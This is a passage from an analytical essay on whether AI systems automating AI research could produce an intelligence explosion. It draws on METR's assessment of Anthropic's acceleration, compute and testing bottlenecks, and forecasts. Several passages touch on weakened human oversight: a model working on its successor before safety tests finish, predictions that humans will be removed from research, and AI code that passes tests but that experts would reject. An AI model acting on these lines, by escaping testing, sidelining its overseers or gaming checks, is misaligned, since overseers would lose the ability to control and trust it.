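The result reverses if useful experiments have to grow with frontier training runs. Progress then depends on how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford, and the price of each rose faster than wages. On this measure σ is about −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A company with a fixed stock of chips could run only a fixed number of these experiments, so millions of extra researchers would hardly speed up its research. More efficient software wouldn't help, because it would increase the effective size of experiments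 and frontier runs by the same proportion. Progress would accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The main reply to this objection is that small experiments may be enough. If researchers can predict frontier results from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. This could remove the bottleneck, but only if the experiments they need keep getting smaller relative to frontier models. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly produce better ways to extrapolate. However, small experiments would have underrated the transformer and other methods that work best at large scale.

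The existing data can't settle the question. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI, which also relied on media reports, concluded that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, which is hard to reconcile with a one-third ratio. The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell from 2.6 to 0.9, just below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

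Recent theory doesn't resolve it either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiments, training and the running of AI researchers as separate uses of computing power, and too little for any one of them could weaken the feedback loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour, but leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments.

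Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ directly. Company records could also help, since they might show the smallest experiment that correctly predicted the full-scale benefit of each method used in a frontier model. If the size of these experiments has grown in proportion to frontier runs, the bottleneck is real. If it has stayed about the same, software progress could probably accelerate without more chips. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research.

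### Research that has to happen in order

Even with plenty of chips, a company can't do all its research at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, implement and test improvements, probably several times over.

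AI research has similar sequences. For example, many computations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but shortening each experiment takes technical advances such as faster chips. If a generation required ten experiments in sequence and each took two days, it would take at least 20 days, however many researchers worked on it.

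Coordination is the other constraint. A million AI researchers have to plan work that doesn't overlap and learn from one another's results. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for the tools that make this possible, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents.

In his model, the timing of an explosion depends on how fast these tools improve. If they keep up with the growth in research labour, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

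Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly. He thinks this could bring a large one-time gain. But copies of the same model share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

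Nobody knows where the limit lies. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

### Long rounds can contain several generations

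Ord calls the length of one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time". "Round" is a clearer name for the cycle here, because one cycle can contain several model generations.

Growth approaches a vertical line only if rounds shorten quickly enough. If the first round takes 90 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 180 days. If the rounds instead take 90 days, 45 days, 30 days, 22.5 days and so on, with the nth round taking 1/n as long as the first, the total time has no limit.

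Ord thinks rounds will probably reach some minimum length. He describes a path where growth accelerates while rounds get shorter, then settles into a steady but much faster exponential, and finally flattens as AI systems approach some limit. He warns that the steady phase could still be dangerous, because a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

Long rounds therefore don't guarantee slow progress. At a tenfold pace a generation takes 18 days on average, so a 90-day training run would have to deliver about five generations at once to keep up. On Epoch's index, five generations are about 35 points, more than twice the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. A board would have three months between decisions, but each decision would concern a much larger step. Ord points out that with larger jumps between releases, society would lose the opportunity to learn from the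 ill effects of moderately powerful models.

He suggests requiring frontier companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for pre-training and the reinforcement learning that follows. The reports would also need to include the gain per round, because length alone doesn't show how fast capability is rising.

### Feedback from the world and safety testing

Chan and colleagues say that advances in fields such as biology might depend more on slow or costly real-world feedback than advances in coding and mathematics do. If model generations are measured by programming ability, they could therefore shorten to weeks while laboratory science still progressed much more slowly.

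Forethought was sceptical that data bottlenecks would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating. It was responding to the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years to collect. That objection is weaker for AI research itself, because AI agents can test changes to software and generate data from the results.

Safety testing also takes time. Testers can try out early versions during training, but they can't examine the finished model until training ends. They can run thousands of short tests at once on separate copies, but extra copies don't shorten a two-week trial of how people use a model.

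A fixed testing period matters more as everything else speeds up. Suppose, for illustration, that testing takes 14 days of a 182-day generation and can't be shortened. If the rest of the work becomes ten times faster, the generation takes about 31 days, so the overall speed-up is about sixfold. Even if all the other work took no time, the generation would last 14 days.

A company could avoid the delay by using the new model for research while the tests were still running, but the tests would then no longer stop a dangerous model from working on its successor. A company in a hurry could also skip testing altogether, which it could not do with a training run. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before internal deployment. AI systems could speed up some of the safety work, although Chan and colleagues also note that recent generations have become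 harder to oversee.

### Which generations could last weeks

How short a generation can get depends largely on the kind of improvement. In Ord's examples, a feedback loop takes seconds for a new scaffold, months for better pre-training, and decades for a successor to EUV lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips.

An updated model could plausibly arrive every few weeks if it combined an existing pre-trained model with further post-training, better tools or a more efficient way of running it. Each update is less certain to bring a full generation's gain, and the series would probably slow until a new pre-trained model replaced the old one.

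A new large pre-training run is harder to shorten. Cutting it from 90 days to 30 at equal capability takes a threefold efficiency gain, or about seven months of progress if efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. Monthly runs therefore look achievable if companies accept less capable models than longer runs would produce. Weekly runs would need much larger gains or many more chips, and the experiments and tests would have to fit into the same week or overlap with other runs.

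Chan and colleagues expect manufacturing and construction to take years, so generations that depend on new hardware would be the hardest to shorten. A company could still improve its software every few weeks in the meantime, but it would have to use chips it already had or could buy.

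## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Anthropic and OpenAI both use their own models heavily in AI research, but no AI company claims to have fully automated it. The most detailed attempt to measure the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November and based on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

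At that pace, a generation that would have taken six months takes three. That is still much longer than a few weeks, but Anthropic reached this pace while people were still running the research. The growth models assume a later starting point, when research is fully automated.

### What METR measured inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

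The main measurement comes from METR, which compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on benchmarks before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have since risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analytical choices, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations that METR offers for why the all-developer figure is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish.

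| Estimate | Speed-up over Anthropic's earlier pace | Time for a six-month generation |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 96 days (65 to 121) |
| AECI, other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 63 to 165 days |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 130 days |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) | 91 days (61 to 140) |

Even the highest of these figures leaves about two months per generation. At the lowest, a board would hardly notice the difference.

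The data include three models that Anthropic has not released, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a generation takes 96 days. Models 2 and 4 were finished only two or three months apart, so on trend the gain between them would be about one generation or less. The dates therefore don't show that Anthropic produces a generation every month or so, or how long each run lasted, since runs can overlap.

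Anthropic's estimates are similar. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) cites a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 from the safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September. The equivalent document for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

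Anthropic may have suspected a doubling earlier. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's commentary on the assessment, reports that in the private version of the same document the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. With estimates this close to two, small changes in method could determine whether the company reports a doubling.

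### Why the pace doubled

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, which would be the simplest explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept adding training compute, but it had been doing that before October 2025 as well.

The finding is relevant to the dispute over whether extra research labour can speed up progress without extra chips. If training compute grew no faster than before while progress roughly doubled, something else must have become more productive. But this doesn't show that a software feedback loop could run on a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's stock wasn't fixed. METR's statement also covers only training compute, not the computing power used for experiments.

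Benchmark progress comes from both software and computing power, so if the total rate doubles while computing power contributes at its old rate, software progress must have more than doubled. Suppose each accounted for half of Anthropic's earlier progress. Software progress would then have to triple for the total to double, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total would become 1.6 to 5 for software alone.

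METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this figure substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

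80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment, gives an argument for crediting AI with the acceleration. A hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but could not explain why it has lasted.

A new way of training models can evidently be followed by a long period of faster progress, even if people do nearly all the research. Epoch AI found that its public capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. The growth of METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI later tested four measures of capability and found that progress had sped up on three, apparently because of reasoning models. The faster rise in Epoch's index has lasted for about two years.

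Anthropic's acceleration since October 2025 is about as large as the one Epoch found in 2024. Determining whether AI assistance or another improvement in training caused it would require knowing which changes produced the gains and whether people or AI developed them. Anthropic wanted to keep that kind of detail confidential.

In METR's interviews, Anthropic's researchers said that AI sped up their work mainly as an assistant. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. But researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to them that such contributions might come soon.

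### What the redactions prevent readers from checking

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material.

Bot Mutiny lists the main kinds of information METR saw but could not describe publicly: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public version also has no figures for individual stages of training, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic has become faster at large pre-training runs or mainly at post-training. This matters for any forecast of weekly or monthly model generations, because a doubling that came from post-training could stall until the next large model was ready.

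The estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is similarly hard to check. So is METR's finding that no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it isn't confident in its current view.

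METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. This is more cautious than the reading of Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and takes METR to imply that the redacted evidence is stronger than the published evidence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports disagreements within METR's team. The full report might persuade some readers that the speed-up is less than twofold.

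Anthropic also limited the investigation by denying a small number of METR's requests for data. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one of its team members had a conflict of interest, having received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

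Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He also mentioned commercial sensitivity, which surely matters to a company about to sell shares. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

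An analysis that separated pre-training from post-training, and gains from AI assistance from other gains, would let outsiders test METR's two most important judgements. Another overall figure alone would add little. Anthropic could perhaps provide the breakdown without describing the methods themselves.

### Why staff report much larger gains

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found for the company. In October, those using its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain.

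METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Some came from informal Slack polls, staff put little effort into them, and one person's gain is not the same as the company's gain. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, citing the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It added that its previous research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

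Even if the employees were right, the company would not be moving 12 times as fast. Suppose people's work takes up half of a project's time and waiting for experiments and training runs takes up the other half. Making the people 12 times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling their speed to 24 times would raise this only to about 1.9.

Surveys outside Anthropic have found smaller individual gains. METR's *Featured Research* summarises a survey of 349 technical workers who used AI tools in early 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain was that large.

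Records of finished work avoid the problems of self-assessment, but the output is hard to value. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors added eight times as much finished code per day to the shared codebase as before AI. In a piece listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make an individual researcher more than twice as productive. The estimated productivity gain is smaller than the increase in code partly because, when code takes less effort to write, people write programs they wouldn't previously have thought worthwhile. These extra programs may be useful, but they are probably less valuable on average than the ones people wrote before.

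### Claude's share of the work and OpenAI's "intern"

Anthropic also publishes an automation index, which tracks the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so an error common to those models could affect both the work and its measurement.

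The index measures who does the research, so it doesn't directly show the speed-up. If it measured shares of working time, and the part Claude led took no time, the remaining 74% would limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times. For a twofold speed-up, AI would also have to help with the work that people lead. This fits with Anthropic's researchers telling METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant.

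Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the share's rapid rise in Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But six months of growth from almost nothing is little evidence of where the growth will slow. Researchers probably delegated the easiest work first, and the rest may include choosing research directions and judging ambiguous results.

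OpenAI defines its "automated research intern" capability milestone as a system that handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the company's research priorities. Even among successful agent tasks of four to eight hours, more than half needed human intervention, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026).

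A system can meet this definition without speeding up the research programme much. If an agent finishes a three-day task in an hour, a researcher still has to specify the task, check the result and decide what to do next. The team saves the full three days only if it would otherwise have been waiting for that result. The two companies' measures therefore neither contradict nor independently confirm METR's estimate.

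### Why public data show less acceleration

Outside Anthropic, the evidence for a speed-up in 2026 is much weaker. Epoch's public index stayed close to its trend that year. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If AI were already making research much faster across the industry, one might expect at least one of these measures to improve faster.

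Unreleased models explain part of the difference. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Anthropic's test of how well a model could substitute for the company's own researchers shows how much an unreleased model can matter. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the scores as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for the unreleased Model 2. Without Model 2, the scores would suggest no progress.

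But secrecy can be only part of the explanation. If a company released every model three months after finishing it, the public curve would lag the internal one by three months but rise just as steeply. Holding models back hides an acceleration only if the delay is getting longer or the acceleration is very recent. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025, so released models should show at least some of it. Adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate only from 1.7 to 1.9.

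The public index also measures something different, because Epoch's trend follows the best models from any company, while METR compares Anthropic with its own past. A company that is behind can double its pace while catching up without changing the pace at the frontier. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the doubling would be a return to its competitors' pace, and would be weaker evidence of how fast the whole industry could go.

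Adding companies' figures together can also make growth appear to accelerate when each company is growing at a steady rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd shows this with revenue, which doesn't depend on benchmarks. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Over the period, OpenAI's revenue grew roughly three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's roughly tenfold. The combined rate rose towards Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

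A fair comparison would put every finished model from several companies, released or not, on one index and date each by the end of its training. No outside organisation has published this. For now, the evidence for a doubling is stronger at Anthropic than across the industry, and the estimate of 1.4 when all developers' models are included is a reason for caution about both.

### What experiments with AI researchers show

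METR's estimate covers what it calls well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have accelerated as much. Experiments in which AI agents do research give some idea of the difference.

The largest gains come from tasks with a clear score. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model receives code that trains a small language model and tries to make the code run faster. In a year, the best result rose from about a threefold speed-up to about 52-fold. That result doubled roughly four times while the company's overall pace of progress doubled about once.

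An agent working on such a task can quickly measure the effect of each change and discard those that don't help. The starting code must also have been very wasteful for a 52-fold improvement to be possible. Engineers have already worked hard on the code for frontier training runs, so there is less waste to remove. AlphaEvolve improved language-model training by only 1%.

Anthropic has also given AI agents a more research-like problem, weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model is trained using guidance from a weaker one. This is a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can score a method by how much of the strong model's ability it brings out, which makes the problem suitable for automation because agents can try many ideas in parallel and keep the best. But a high score doesn't show that the method would work on a frontier model, for which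 nobody has the correct answers to score against.

Agents have done worse when people judged the research as a whole. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with an OpenAI model on one of the questions went much the same way. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly, but the ability to do the engineering was evidently not enough.

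In ordinary programming, AI-written work can also pass a test without satisfying an expert. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that uses automatic tests to grade solutions to real software problems. METR found in March 2026 that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed. Counting every passing solution as finished work would therefore have overstated the AI agents' usefulness about twofold.

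Many steps in a research programme can't be scored by a test. Someone has to choose a question, notice when an experiment measures the wrong thing, and decide which small-scale results justify a large training run. A mistake in that last decision can waste months of computing time. Faster coding lets researchers try more ideas but also gives them more results to judge. If they can't judge results faster, either unread results will pile up or their company will let AI systems do more of the judging.

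### Whether the speed-up will feed on itself

A doubled pace could be a one-time increase or the start of continued acceleration. A year from now, a generation of Anthropic models would still take about three months if the increase happened only once, but about six and a half weeks if the pace had doubled again.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR discussed in July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback from AI to AI research is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself. This is compatible with METR's later estimate, because better tools can double researchers' speed once even if each further improvement adds less speed than the last. The feedback should strengthen as AI takes over more of the work that people still do.

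METR is more worried about further acceleration, because it saw no strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic and found signs that some growth rates had recently risen again. It sees a considerable risk that more capable models will speed up progress further, though it says it may have missed important bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculating that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

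The conclusion depends mostly on that "if". METR has about one year of data since the pace changed, and a line with a single bend fits a one-time increase in pace as well as it fits the start of a continuing acceleration. The 2024 acceleration on Epoch's index looked like a one-time increase, with a steeper but roughly straight line after it. AI assistance might keep increasing the pace, because better models can improve the assistance itself, but the published data don't yet show this.

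The assessment should still lead people who expected very little acceleration before full automation to raise their estimates. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the SlowCorp thought experiment, had predicted a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's range starts at 1.3. METR had also thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power.

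Anthropic's next few models will provide a better test than further analysis of the existing ones. If a model finished in mid-2027 lies on the trend line that began in October 2025, a one-time step will be the more likely explanation; if it lies well above that line and computing power has not grown faster, compounding will be. By then, Anthropic may already have used that model for months to build its successor.

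## What surveys, scenarios and exercises predict

Nobody has yet observed AI research running without people, so predictions about it come from forecasters, AI researchers, and people who write scenarios or take part in exercises. When these people disagree, they often have different events in mind, so it matters exactly which event each is predicting.

### Six years of progress in two

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot survey that the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports that eight of the 18 participants were experts in forecasting AI, five of whom had a relevant degree or research experience. The other ten were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

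The main question was whether, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress in effective compute, which combines bigger training runs with better methods. If a new model is trained with twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need half as much computing power to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

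| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The 18% figure is therefore the superforecasters' alone. When asked to assume AI systems that could outdo researchers for a month at a time, they more than doubled their estimate, while the experts' median hardly moved. Both groups still thought it unlikely that progress would triple. Under the stronger condition that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

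A pace three times that of 2018–2024 is modest next to the growth models. It would shorten a six-month generation to 61 days. It is even more modest by 2026 standards, because Epoch's index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024. If effective compute sped up in the same proportion, the question was about a pace only about 1.6 times the industry's current one. Anthropic's recent doubling would probably be enough if it lasted two years and other frontier companies matched it.

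Participants also disagreed about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including a COVID-scale disaster and a year in which world energy use halved or doubled. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for each event, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when participants assumed a tenfold acceleration. METR calls the results only suggestive, and some of the medians are fragile because individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

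### What 25 researchers expect

Interviews provide more detail about researchers' reasons than about probabilities. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. They found seven participants through papers on topics such as self-improvement, eight through conference workshops and ten through recommendations and contacts, so the sample probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics.

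Twenty of the 25 researchers counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described roughly the same sequence, in which AI first helps with programming, then handles parts of a research project, then runs whole research cycles. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path between these steps, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

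Each side offered an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers cited their first-hand experience of rapid progress and said their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improvement. Academics said their culture rewards criticism, and that a researcher who raises the subject risks looking like a crank. Some participants added that companies attract believers and need to impress investors. Company researchers therefore have better information, but also a stronger motive to expect fast progress.

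The interviews address the future of human control more directly than the pilot survey does. One company researcher argued that human time would stop limiting progress once models could judge their own answers. A professor thought that at full automation people would become the bottleneck and "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". These are individual predictions, but Field and colleagues found a related fear in 17 interviews, that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

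The interviewers also asked about a rule proposed at a 2024 dialogue of AI scientists in Beijing, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Participants were split on such fixed limits. One objected that making a limit precise enough to enforce means it matches the intended danger less closely. OpenAI's definition of a generational improvement has the same problem. Another participant, who had left a frontier company, called such limits "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all participants favoured more transparency.

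Transparency would matter most if the strongest research models never reached the public. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. Those who expected secrecy mostly cited competitive advantage and scarce chips, while those who expected release cited companies' need for revenue. The paper's abstract reports that 17 of 25 participants held a looser expectation, that advanced systems would increasingly be reserved for companies or governments.

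All these counts are approximate. One author devised the categories alone, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions for its charts.

### Four models of automation

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed-door workshop to identify the assumptions behind such disagreements. People from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society met for a day and a half. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently, and it describes four of the ways they pictured it.

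| Model | What happens to research | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does a growing share of the work, and a boost of perhaps 20% compounds to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times | Their involvement falls towards zero |
| Fizzle | AI does a growing share, but the results are too weak to drive further gains, and capabilities level off | They do less of the work |
| Amdahl's law | AI automates some tasks, and those it can't do limit the overall pace | They stay closely involved |
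| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | They remain central |

The last column is relevant to human approval. In the first model, people leave the research process altogether, whereas in the fourth, progress could be fast with people still central to the research. Even then, they might not keep control of the important decisions, because a company could need people for new ideas and still let AI systems decide which experiments to launch.

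Much of the dispute concerns whether the tasks AI can't yet do resemble those it has already learned. In 2025 models still struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. To some participants this suggested limited general intelligence, while others blamed the surrounding software and expected engineers to fix it soon. Rapid automation of coding can also be interpreted in two ways. It may free effort for automating everything else, or it may only bring companies sooner to the tasks that are hard to specify and check.

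Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the argument in time, because each side can argue that contrary evidence is temporary. Anthropic's doubled pace, for example, fits all four models, since each allows for an early gain. How researchers use the time AI saves them would be better evidence. The expanding pie gains support if they keep finding new work that only they can do, and loses it if each new AI model leaves them with less to do.

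Experiments are another source of disagreement. The five researchers interviewed for Forethought's earlier study, *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress*, said that small experiments are limited mostly by the time it takes to code them. AI could quickly reduce that time, but these researchers too were unsure whether small experiments could stand in for large ones.

Participants at the CSET workshop also differed on how soon the outside world would notice. Governments would have some time to respond before automation inside the companies had effects elsewhere if skill at AI research carried over slowly to fields such as medicine and manufacturing, but very little if it carried over at once. Participants still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that preparation should start now.

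### Forecasts of when research will be automated

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, predicts when AI will reach certain milestones. One is the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

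In August the AI Futures Project published a simple calculation of this kind. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made the companies' programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over unaided work, and that the gain was doubling every five months. He assumed the automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

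The forecast depends on uncertain inputs. The same calculation gives spring 2030 if the true speed-up in August was only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and late 2027 if the gain doubles every three and a half months, as one reading of Anthropic's staff surveys implies. The group's two other methods, which extrapolate METR's time horizon and AI companies' revenue, produced similar dates. Kokotajlo found this agreement encouraging, though the group concedes that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its views.

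The forecasts moved again after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) uses a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. By November all of them thought it likely in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

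That is a large change to base mainly on one assessment. The group takes METR's central estimates to mean that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. At the bottom of METR's range, the figure would be about 1.2, still assuming that AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

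Others read the same evidence more cautiously. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the extrapolations altogether. He argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. His evidence covers messy work that benchmarks leave out, but four months is a short time to judge a trend.

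Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that there was a roughly 60% chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported at the time. This event is stricter in one respect than the arrival of superhuman AI researchers, because it rules out human approval. A company could have such researchers and still require a person to approve each training run.

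*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI scientists, industry figures and policy researchers. The vast majority of these forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In the spring of 2026 the panel's median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

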